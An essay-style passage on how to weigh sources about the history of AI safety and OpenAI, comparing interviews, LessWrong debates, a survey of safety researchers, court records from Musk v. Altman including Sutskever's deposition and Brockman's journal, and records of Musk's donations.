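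Patel's interviews are useful in a different way, because guests were often talking about things they did not yet understand. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025), a blog post about the book, quotes Amodei on why language models need so much more data than people do. He suggested that there was "some missing factor". The recording would be evidence against any later claim that he had understood the matter all along. The dated episodes are a better source than the book for establishing who foresaw what, because Patel and Leech arranged the book's excerpts by topic rather than by date. The last chapter sets the guests' forecasts for AGI side by side, with dates from 2025 to 2040, but according to a footnote, each guest defines AGI differently.

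### How a forum disputes its past

People described in a community history on a forum can reply directly beneath it, unlike people described in a book. In 2026 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, posted a long retrospective of AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, the first of five planned parts. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend. Ngo argued that the field's founders had treated alignment as a deep scientific problem, but that the field later abandoned this approach for incremental engineering and the pursuit of power.

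Much of Ngo's criticism was about funding. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's move into AI safety, had heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but gave them little weight, partly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He changed his mind after *Superintelligence* impressed prominent people. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016, and in 2017 it gave MIRI a small fraction of what it gave OpenAI. Ngo thought Karnofsky had misjudged the risk for eight years by relying on prestige, then made much the same mistake when he chose whom to fund. Ngo also thought MIRI had been right early and deserved far more funding.

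Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and early LessWrong writer, replied that Ngo was too easy on MIRI. Dai wrote that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. When Ngo asked for a source, Dai cited a plan from about 2013, which he did not recall MIRI clearly retracting, and something a former MIRI researcher had told him after 2016. He conceded that by then MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of system. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating the case, and added that MIRI's plan would at least have failed harmlessly, because it began with theory.

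Neither of them cited a MIRI document from 2016, so the exchange doesn't settle what a bigger grant would have achieved. But it raises a question that a historian could answer and that readers of Ngo's essay alone might not have thought to ask.

Votes affect which of these replies people see. Dai's comment had the most upvotes and appeared first, which frustrated Ngo because he thought it hardly engaged with his argument. LessWrong readers vote separately on whether they value a comment and whether they agree with it, and many disagreed with Dai's claim about MIRI even though his comment was at the top. A newcomer who reads only the essay and the first reply will see a dispute between two long-standing members. The site also gives more voting power to people whose earlier posts were popular, so established members have more say over which version of their history stays visible.

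Ngo named so many people that he published without first showing most of them the text, and he invited corrections. The first version left out that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, because Ngo had not yet read that part of Mallaby's book. He later added the episode, citing Mallaby, who had interviewed Thiel and reported Legg's memory of what Yudkowsky said. Ngo's retrospective therefore depends on Mallaby's biography for this episode, though a future author who finds the story in both might take them for independent sources.

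### Whether insiders flatter their field

Readers might reasonably expect a community's account of itself to be too kind, because members depend on one another for jobs and grants, and a company that films its own founders is unlikely to release a damaging conversation. Anthropic's founders do praise themselves. When one of them remarked that opinion about safety research had been shifting, another replied that they had "been helping to shift" it, and the first agreed.

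McLean's respondents were much harsher. Gleave told him that the community had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, thought that most of what people in the field were doing was probably a mistake. The commonest complaints were:

- Nine respondents thought the field relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
- Eight thought it too insular.
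- Six thought it communicated badly with the public.
- Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed.
- Four thought that too many people deferred to a few leaders.

McLean warned readers to take his results lightly. He asked people to name mistakes, which would have produced criticism from almost anyone. His counts are also minimums, because he did not raise every topic with every person. Three respondents said that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause. The other thirteen didn't discuss it, so the number who opposed such campaigns could be anywhere from three to sixteen.

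The critics also tended to recommend something close to their own work.

| Critic | Complaint | The critic's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave | Too much abstract argument | Runs an organisation that does experimental research |
| Gillian Hadfield | Too little attention to social science | Professor of law who studies social norms |
| Holly Elmore | Too little faith in the public and governments | Campaigns publicly for a pause |
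| Ngo | Too little fundamental science | Studies the mathematical foundations of rational agents |

This doesn't make them insincere. Elmore presumably campaigns because she thinks public pressure works. Ngo acknowledged that readers could see him as promoting his own field, but said he had dismissed that field during his first five years in AI safety and moved into it because of the arguments in his essay. Still, most of the apparent self-criticism in these accounts is criticism of colleagues with a different approach, and MIRI, one of the main targets, was absent from McLean's sample. Ngo was one of the seventeen people in that sample. He complained there that AI safety was too inclined to seek power, and he made a similar complaint in his retrospective, so the two accounts are not independent evidence on this point.

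Criticism of one's own work is rarer and more informative. Amodei, Chris Olah and four others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 to connect worries about AI with ordinary machine-learning research. In Anthropic's conversation, one of the founders, apparently Olah, said that the paper's list of problems hadn't "held up that well". He credited the paper with political influence rather than scientific foresight, calling it an important moment in building a consensus and recalling that he had talked to some twenty researchers at Google Brain to win support for it.

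Insiders can therefore criticise their field's judgement harshly and still be generous about its importance. Critics such as LeCun make the more basic objection that the danger is not what the field thinks it is. Nobody McLean interviewed would have made that objection in full.

### Blame as a claim of influence

Ngo wrote that the alignment field had become "one of the biggest forces" pushing AI capabilities forward. This sounds like a confession, but it also credits a few hundred people with changing the course of a vast industry. Similarly, Daniel Filan, another of McLean's respondents, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. He added that he wasn't sure how far the safety community had created the three AI companies.

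One of Anthropic's founders says that the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI did the company's work on scaling, because the team thought that forecasting AI progress would help people take safety seriously. Amodei gave a second reason, that a model had to be clever enough to learn from human feedback before it could be trained on it. Ngo regards the same group's work as a disaster for the field's original aims. Since an admirer and a critic agree that people concerned with safety did much of the work, the claim is well supported. But neither has shown that language models would have developed much more slowly without those people.

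Blame, like praise, depends on what would have happened anyway. If the probability that OpenAI or a competitor would have scaled up anyway was 0.9, safety researchers can have raised it by at most 0.1. Psychologists who studied married couples found that partners overclaimed responsibility for arguments and mess as well as for housework. If the safety community also remembers its own part best, it could overestimate its guilt for the same reason.

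Some people who replied to Ngo doubted that different choices would have helped. One thought that capabilities had advanced faster than alignment simply because they were easier to advance, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. Another said that Anthropic had done more alignment research than a company in its place would have.

Ngo anticipated part of this objection. He argued that if either of two groups would have caused a harm alone, both are still responsible for joining in. This is a plausible moral principle, but it separates guilt from influence, so a historian can accept it and still reject the claim that the field was one of the biggest forces behind AI progress.

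That claim is stronger for some events than for others. Google had invented the transformer and, in May 2021, announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, so large language models would very probably have existed without OpenAI. But Google released a chatbot to the general public only after ChatGPT appeared. People from the safety community may therefore have had more influence on when companies began competing for users than on whether anyone built the models.

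The size of that influence also depends on who belongs to "the alignment community", a phrase that one of Ngo's readers questioned. The community helped to found most of the leading companies if it includes Legg, who commented on LessWrong early on, and everyone who joined OpenAI because of concerns about AGI, but it did much less if it includes only the people who worked on alignment full time. An author who uses the wide definition to credit the community with founding companies and the narrow one to describe the field's ideals will make the community seem more powerful and more corrupted than either definition supports.

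### The people these accounts leave out

Academic researchers appear in these histories mostly as people who failed to listen. Ngo had criticised statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems generalise from examples, for neglecting the kind of large networks that later succeeded. Rif A. Saurous, a graduate student in a leading laboratory at MIT from 1997 to 2002, read a draft and corrected him. Saurous recalled that researchers there had used models with as many parameters as data points and knew these were their best models. He also admitted that they had dismissed neural networks partly because they could never reproduce LeCun's results, and had told themselves that methods with better theory were the way forward. Ngo printed the full comment, in which an outsider had rebutted an unfair criticism and supplied a better one.

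The safety community's accounts of its own history also give little attention to scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and the concentration of power. Two of McLean's respondents thought that safety researchers had dismissed these scholars too quickly, but McLean's sample was not meant to include people who reject the field's main premise. Such critics could describe how the safety community looked to researchers competing with it for attention. The accounts also omit the data workers whom Hao interviewed, although training on human feedback depends on people who compare and label a model's answers.

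Officials are the most surprising omission, since several of McLean's respondents regretted that the field had neglected government for so long. American Affairs found almost nothing about policy in *The Scaling Era*. In Anthropic's conversation, one founder described going to the White House with Amodei in 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told them, in his paraphrase, that the government was watching them. Officials who prepared that meeting would know why they had invited Anthropic and whether anything the company said changed what the government did next.

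## What court records add to the published accounts

Founders who give interviews and researchers who post retrospectives choose what to tell. A lawsuit takes away some of that choice, because a court can make people hand over private documents and answer hostile questions under oath. OpenAI's leaders had to do both in Musk v. Altman, and anyone can now read parts of a journal that Brockman kept in 2017 and much of the participants' sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal in November 2023.

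### How a lawsuit produces evidence

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. In court he cast himself as the defender of its original commitment to safety, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Lawyers for both sides could demand evidence about this disputed history that no reporter could get.

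Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal through discovery, the stage before a trial when each side can require relevant documents from the other. The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* reports that the public first learned of the journal in January 2026, when the lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages of it. A biographer who didn't know about the journal couldn't have asked for it, and Brockman probably wouldn't have offered it.

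A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, in answer to lawyers' questions. Sutskever gave his in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. The lawyers questioned him about numbered documents, known as exhibits. Exhibit 19 was a 52-page memo about Altman that he had written for OpenAI's directors. Exhibit 20 was a newspaper article by Hagey, so he had to say under oath which of her sentences about him were true.

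At trial, lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses, often using the witnesses' own old messages. According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, OpenAI's lawyer showed Musk documents that contradicted his testimony and confronted him with having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses". Such documents are more useful to a historian than some of the questioning, which was mostly for show, though jurors may learn something from it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asking Altman whether he was honest. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes when Molo challenged him.

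The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The jurors did not consider the merits, as Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* points out, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to Musk. Musk said he would appeal.

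The verdict does bear on one small part of the history, Musk's account of when the alleged betrayal took place. He testified that he did not believe his co-founders were betraying him until late 2022. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jurors must have thought that any harm, or his reason to suspect it, came before those cut-offs, so they can't have taken his dates at face value.

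### What lawyers and judges keep out

Lawyers ask for what might help their client. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, and several lawyers have copies. When Musk's team complained that it hadn't received the memo, Sutskever's lawyer replied that the team had never requested it. Even the documents Sutskever saw were presented with a slant. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Musk's side had given Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted.

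Privilege, the rule that protects confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients, blocked other questions, such as what Sutskever's lawyers had told him about who else had the Brockman memo. His lawyer also instructed him not to disclose the value of his stake in OpenAI. He did say that it had grown since he left and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Brockman had to be more specific at the trial, where he put his own stake at almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk owns a competitor. Such witnesses have a large financial interest in what people believe, even when they testify under oath.

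Courts also seal documents. Early in 2026 the court released thousands of pages, but only parts of the depositions, according to Techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, a repost of a news column. In the copy of Sutskever's deposition that circulated online, Molo asks why the board agreed to resign and bring Altman back. About 130 pages are missing after the question, and no answer appears.

For a history of AI safety, the rules about relevance distort the court record most. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported that Gonzalez Rogers made it clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate over AI's dangers. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had regarded two of his fellow directors as experts in AI safety. His own lawyer objected, the lawyers argued about whether the subject was relevant, and he never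 answered. Anyone who counts how often safety comes up in the court record will therefore underestimate how much the participants cared about it.

### Altman's dismissal, from the announcement to the books

Four directors voted to remove Altman: Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. On 17 November 2023 the board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. According to Fortune (2024), this left the impression that clumsy amateurs had wronged Altman for no good reason.

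Reporters had to rely on people who would talk, and the directors mostly wouldn't. Executives and investors who wanted Altman back had good reason to brief the press. Within days, Hao and Warzel published an article that relied on current and former employees. It described a struggle between staff who wanted to release products quickly and staff who feared what AI might do. Reuters then reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a powerful discovery shortly before the firing, though other reporters soon heard that the directors had received no such letter. For about a week, fear of dangerous AI looked like the leading explanation for the firing.

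One record written before the outcome was known suggested otherwise. The directors hired Emmett Shear to run OpenAI, a job he held for about three days. On 20 November he posted that he had checked their reasons before accepting, and that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had a motive to say this, because he was trying to calm the staff. But he had just been dealing with the people who voted, which few of the reporters' informants could claim.

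When Toner spoke to the press in December, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) led with her complaint that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. That complaint doesn't explain why she had voted to fire Altman. The following March, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The investigators attributed the firing to a loss of trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. This counted against the safety explanation, but OpenAI kept the full findings private, so readers have only the company's summary.

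Toner finally gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She admitted that he could offer an innocent explanation for any single case. But after years of this, she said, all four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them, which she thought made independent oversight of the company impossible.

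Toner brought safety back into the story by saying that the board couldn't find out how cautious OpenAI was. This is easy to confuse with a dispute over how cautious OpenAI should be, but an account can be right about one and wrong about the other. Toner also had an interest in the answer, since she had lost her seat and much of her reputation over the affair. She spoke in the same month that Sutskever and other safety researchers left OpenAI, when people were probably more receptive to her version than they would have been in November.

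The books followed a year later. Hagey published an extract from hers in the Wall Street Journal before it came out. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the extract, describes it as based on insider accounts. Hagey's main discovery was that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had brought the directors complaints and screenshots. She also gave a concrete example of the sort Toner had mentioned. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

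Hao told much the same story and quoted Sutskever as saying that Altman shouldn't be the one with his finger on the button for AGI. If Sutskever said this, he cared about Altman's character partly because he thought the technology was dangerous. He might have put up with a leader he distrusted for longer at a company with a less dangerous product.

### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever's deposition offers an unusual chance to check a biographer's account against sworn testimony from someone she wrote about. He said he had never spoken to Hagey for the article. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read him a sentence in which Hagey wrote that he had been waiting for the right board dynamics to replace Altman. He confirmed it and said he had wanted a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He rejected another sentence, in which Hagey wrote that he had expected the employees to cheer,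 and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

Both sentences describe what he was thinking, but Hagey must have got them from somebody else. One was right, and the other was more dramatic than what he remembers. He may be misremembering, but hindsight bias would tend to make him recall having foreseen the employees' revolt, and he told the lawyers he hadn't.

Most of the new information concerned Sutskever's memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for it. He believed the right response was to fire Altman, which he had been considering for at least a year.

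He also testified that he got most or all of the screenshots from Murati, though he didn't remember exactly. Much of the other material came from her too. For example, he had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Questioning revealed that Murati had told him this after talking to Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also hadn't spoken to the other people whose experiences he described second-hand, and when Eddy asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

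The earlier accounts therefore support each other less than they seemed to, because several of them lead back at least partly to Murati. Before October 2025, a reader could add up Toner's interview, the two books and reports of a long secret memo, and conclude that many people had caught Altman lying, which may still be true. The memo was more than gossip, since a genuine screenshot proves that somebody sent a message, whoever passes it on, but the screenshots can't show which messages Murati left out.

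The charge most closely related to AI safety in the released pages is also one of the weakest. Sutskever had accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a company lawyer thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to be reviewed by the deployment safety board before release. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," although at the time he had thought he did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

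Sutskever's deposition weakens the case that concern about safety explains the firing, since his stated complaints were about honesty and management, but it gives some support to safety as an explanation of how the directors behaved afterwards. He recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, more or less, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her. A director who cared mainly about the company wouldn't have held her view.

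### The call with Anthropic

Sutskever also described a call between OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after the firing. They discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, which The Information noted could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever remembered both Amodeis on the call, excited but worried about practical obstacles, and the proposal was dropped almost at once. He was very unhappy about the proposal. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and recalled that Toner was the most supportive.

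Toner disputed this on social media as soon as the deposition became public. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She also disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger.

The same article wrongly reports that Sutskever identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. He said he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. So the two former directors may not disagree about how the call came about, and neither denies that it took place. They do disagree about what the others thought of the idea. When Eddy asked whether all of them were supportive, Sutskever softened his claim slightly, saying that at the very least none were unsupportive. He hated the proposal, so he could have mistaken his colleagues' willingness to hear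 it out for enthusiasm.

His oath doesn't settle the matter, because he could have misremembered. He also still held a valuable stake in OpenAI, and Toner had good reason not to want people to think she had tried to give the company to a competitor. It also matters that Eddy was the one who raised the merger, shortly after a series of questions linking Toner to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky to his wife, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI stood to gain if the firing looked like a rival's plot. An invitation to the call would probably show who arranged it, but documents are unlikely to show who was keen on the merger.

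### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

In April 2026, three weeks before the trial, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had talked to more than a hundred people. Tech Brew reported that they quoted from Sutskever's memos and also had over 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Amodei's notes start earlier than Murati's screenshots, so they are probably the most independent of the new evidence. But their length suggests that he may already have been building a case, and he now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

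Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small episodes. Some were trivial. Altman apparently told colleagues he was a ping-pong champion, then turned out to be one of the worst players in the office. (He says it was probably a joke.) Marantz also repeated the line about a finger on the button, but Hao had printed it a year earlier, so the repetition doesn't necessarily mean that a second informant confirmed it.

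Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) presented the investigation as a story about one man's honesty, while Tech Brew presented it as a story about a company abandoning its safety commitments. Farrow's description allows for both. He said some of Altman's critics feared that the technology could kill everyone, while others thought that making conflicting promises was bad management even at a company that cared only about profit. A critic with either concern could therefore have supplied the same anecdote.

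Farrow also said that Altman's rivals had been pushing damaging claims about his personal life, for which he and Marantz found no evidence. Some of the material came from Musk's intermediaries, some of whom he was paying. Musk's lawyers also brought up the New Yorker profile when they questioned Altman before the jury. The press and the court record are therefore less separate than they look.

Jurors saw video testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati. All three gave depositions in 2025 that are in the court's files, so the testimony reported in May 2026 may well have been older than the New Yorker article. Toner said that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety and that safety got less priority once the company had a for-profit arm, Courthouse News reported. McCauley had been the quietest of the directors in public. According to Piedmont Exedra, she described a "toxic culture"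 in which people copied Altman's dishonesty, and growing doubts about whether the non-profit board could oversee the business when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

McCauley's testimony is the best evidence that safety was part of the reason for the firing, because it connects the two explanations: the directors distrusted Altman, and they expected the consequences of a mistake to become more serious. But she testified about two years after the firing, when she had already heard many people criticise the board for never explaining itself.

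Asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and said "not always". She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Murati was a source for Sutskever's memo, so her testimony doesn't independently confirm it, but it does add her own account, given under oath, to what Sutskever had relayed. She also criticized Musk, recalling that he had created chaos among OpenAI's executives, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so she wasn't simply helping the side that had called Altman a liar.

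According to the Daily Journal, Altman told the court he doubted that a lack of candour was "the full reason" for his dismissal, and added that the directors had asked him the next morning to come back. He may be right, but staff and investors were already protesting by then, which would explain the invitation even if the directors still thought he was a liar.

The board's vague sentence of November 2023 has proved more accurate than most of what reporters wrote that week. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley have all since said that they stopped trusting Altman, and none has cited a frightening discovery in the laboratory. Safety seems to have mattered, both because some of Altman's alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews and because the directors thought that a company trying to build AGI needed a chief executive they could believe. That indirect connection is the only basis for crediting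 or blaming the AI safety movement for the firing.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private journal seems to avoid most of these problems, because he wrote the disputed 2017 entries only for himself and without knowing what OpenAI would become. But most people who quote the entries quote only a line or two, which can mislead readers.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they would need. They discussed setting up a B-corp, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. Musk wanted control of it, the other founders refused, and the talks failed that September. By November Musk was urging them to merge OpenAI into his car company, Tesla.

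Musk needed to show fraud, which meant proving that somebody lied to him at the moment he donated (Fortune, 2026). Lawyers with that task will search hundreds of pages for admissions, and Musk's found one in Brockman's journal. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers quoted the passage when she sent the case to trial, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said her ruling confirmed substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances".

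OpenAI replied the next day in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), printing longer extracts and accusing Musk of cherry-picking. The table shows some of the words his lawyers quoted alongside the surrounding text.

| Record from 2017 | Words that Musk's lawyers quoted | Words nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of a call with Musk, September | OpenAI should remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor" | Musk asks "how do we transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or something similar |
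| Journal, 6 November | "we truly want the b-corp" | "it's not super clear how we get there" |
| Journal, 6 November | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman drafts a more cautious line, that they have concerns and want to see how fundraising goes |

The September extract is the most misleading. Musk's lawyers presented him as insisting on philanthropy, but in the full sentence he is working out how to leave the non-profit structure behind, or at least add a company to it. He did want the non-profit to survive in some form. But the notes are Brockman's, so they aren't a neutral transcript.

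The line about a lie is harder to interpret, because out of context it reads like a confession that Brockman had deceived Musk. OpenAI says that Musk was demanding a commitment to the non-profit, and that Brockman thought it would be dishonest to give one and then convert. This reading fits what comes next, where Brockman drafts something more guarded to tell Musk. Fortune's version of the passage omits a short sentence in the middle, "don't wanna say that we're committed", which also suggests he was trying to avoid a false promise.

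The longer text of Brockman's journal entry doesn't support OpenAI's sweeping conclusion that "no one ever lied to Elon". Brockman writes that "the true answer is that we want him out" and predicts that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Later in the entry, he decides that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him, and calls the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". People use journals to argue with themselves, and lawyers for either side could find plenty to quote in this entry.

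OpenAI was selective too. It acknowledged that the journal was real but, as Tom's Hardware noted, didn't address a passage in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. The Republic quoted another line, "making the money for us sounds great and all", but the quotation ends there, and the wording suggests that a qualification followed.

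At the trial, Molo asked Brockman about the billion-dollar line just after Brockman had disclosed a stake worth almost thirty times that amount. The line was plainly about money in 2017 too, but it sounds much worse now that he has the money. That impression comes from hindsight, because Brockman could not have known in 2017 how things would turn out.

Sources also disagree about when Musk donated. PBS reported that he gave his roughly $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. If so, a journal entry from November 2017 can't show that anyone lied to him when he gave the money. Finviz reported in *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* that the donations continued until 2020, in which case some came after the entry.

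The journal is strong evidence that by November 2017 Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company without Musk, and that Brockman felt uneasy about it. A historian needs the messages Musk received to establish what they told him.

### The emails about control

One of the surviving messages is an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman. Sutskever wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. He added that Musk had worried that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

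Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman also wanted to continue with it.

Musk's side presents him as a donor defending a charity, and his co-founders as people who reassured him and then did what they liked. The messages support that reading if one starts with Musk's reply. If one starts a few minutes earlier, with Sutskever's email, they support OpenAI's account, in which Musk has just learned that he can't have control and falls back on the non-profit. Altman added at the trial that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. All the messages are genuine, and the assurances to Musk may have been sincere as well, because Brockman could have meant his in September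 and changed his mind by November.

OpenAI's version also has a gap. In the same email, Sutskever told Altman that he and Brockman hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, or whether AGI was really his main motivation. Sutskever wrote this six years before the board fired Altman, so his doubts evidently predated Murati's screenshots.

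## What grant records, tax returns and company filings can correct

Musk wanted control of OpenAI partly because he was paying for so much of it. He has given several figures for his contributions, the smallest of them under oath.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

The largest figure is the billion dollars that Musk, Altman and several other funders jointly pledged in OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) attributes a commitment of up to a billion to Musk alone. That attribution has some basis, because Musk had offered in an email a few weeks before the launch to cover whatever the others didn't provide. According to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), he conceded at the trial that he had said he would commit up to a billion.

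A pledge is not a payment, and the figures for what he paid are much lower.

| Date | Occasion | Musk's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | His posts on X | About $100 million |
| May 2023 | His interview with CNBC | "On the order of $50 million" |
| March 2024 | OpenAI's website | Less than $45 million |
| April 2026 | His testimony | $38 million |

In the first post, which Fortune (2023) quoted, Musk asked how a non-profit to which he had donated about $100 million had become a company worth $30 billion. A week later he wrote that he had given OpenAI its "first $100 million", according to The Tribune. The news site TechCrunch then checked tax returns and state filings, and could trace only $15 million to him (*Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI*, 2023).

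So anyone who relied on the public filings in 2023 would also have been wrong, in the opposite direction. A charity's Form 990 gives the total it received in donations, but the public copy usually omits the donors' names. Private foundations have to list their grants, so some gifts can be traced through the giver's filings. Gifts are harder to trace if the donor uses a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice, because the charity is then legally the giver. OpenAI argued before the trial that Musk couldn't sue over money he had sent through intermediaries, but the judge disagreed.

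Bloomberg reported that the $38 million included rent for OpenAI's offices as well as quarterly donations. That may explain why sources disagree about when his support ended, since he could have kept paying rent after he stopped the donations.

Musk didn't quite give up the larger figure in court. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk valued his money and other contributions, such as his reputation, at more than $100 million in total. They may well have been worth that, but in 2023 he had said that he donated that much in money.

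His share of the early donations is easier to estimate than one might expect. In its 2024 post, OpenAI said that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If *M* is Musk's total and *D* is the other donors' total, in millions of dollars, then

$$\frac{M}{M+D} < \frac{45}{45+90} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The sworn figure of 38 for *M* lowers the limit to 38 ÷ 128, or just under 30 per cent. OpenAI has also put total donations at about $130.5 million, which would make his share 29 per cent, or slightly less if OpenAI didn't count his rent payments as donations. These totals come from the company he was suing, but anyone can check them by adding up the contributions on its annual returns. If he had given $100 million, he would have supplied more than three-quarters of the money.

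His overall share of the funding understates how much OpenAI depended on him at the start, because he was its biggest backer in 2017, when much of the other donors' money had yet to arrive. He told the jury, "Without me, it would not exist." Whether he paid 29 per cent of the bills or 77 per cent, his share can't show if that is true, because it depends on who else would have given the money.

Financial records can also show what a donor asked for in return. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, told the jury that Musk had placed no restrictions on his donations and that no documents supported his story, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. She was arguing her client's case, and the jury never ruled on the point. A signed grant agreement would have prevented much of the argument over what Musk had been promised.

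### Who makes each record, and how late it appears

| Record | Who makes it | Why | What it shows | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant database | The funder | By choice | Recipient, amount, date, sometimes reasons | Usually within months |
| Donations List Website | Vipul Naik and contributors | By choice | Gifts gathered from public sources | After the original source |
| Form 990 | A tax-exempt organisation | US tax law | Total donations, spending, highest salaries | Often about a year after the year it covers |
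| Bankruptcy filings | A failed company | Bankruptcy law | Assets, debts and sales | Only after the company fails |
| Share prospectus | A company selling shares to the public | US securities law | Finances, control, large shareholders, risks | Only when the company decides to sell |

Useful facts in tax returns can come out late. An organisation whose tax year ends in December has until the following May to file its Form 990, and can request six more months. In April 2018, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, citing its tax return for that year. The figure weakens the impression that OpenAI's first researchers gave up money for a cause, though perhaps only slightly, since Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times larger.

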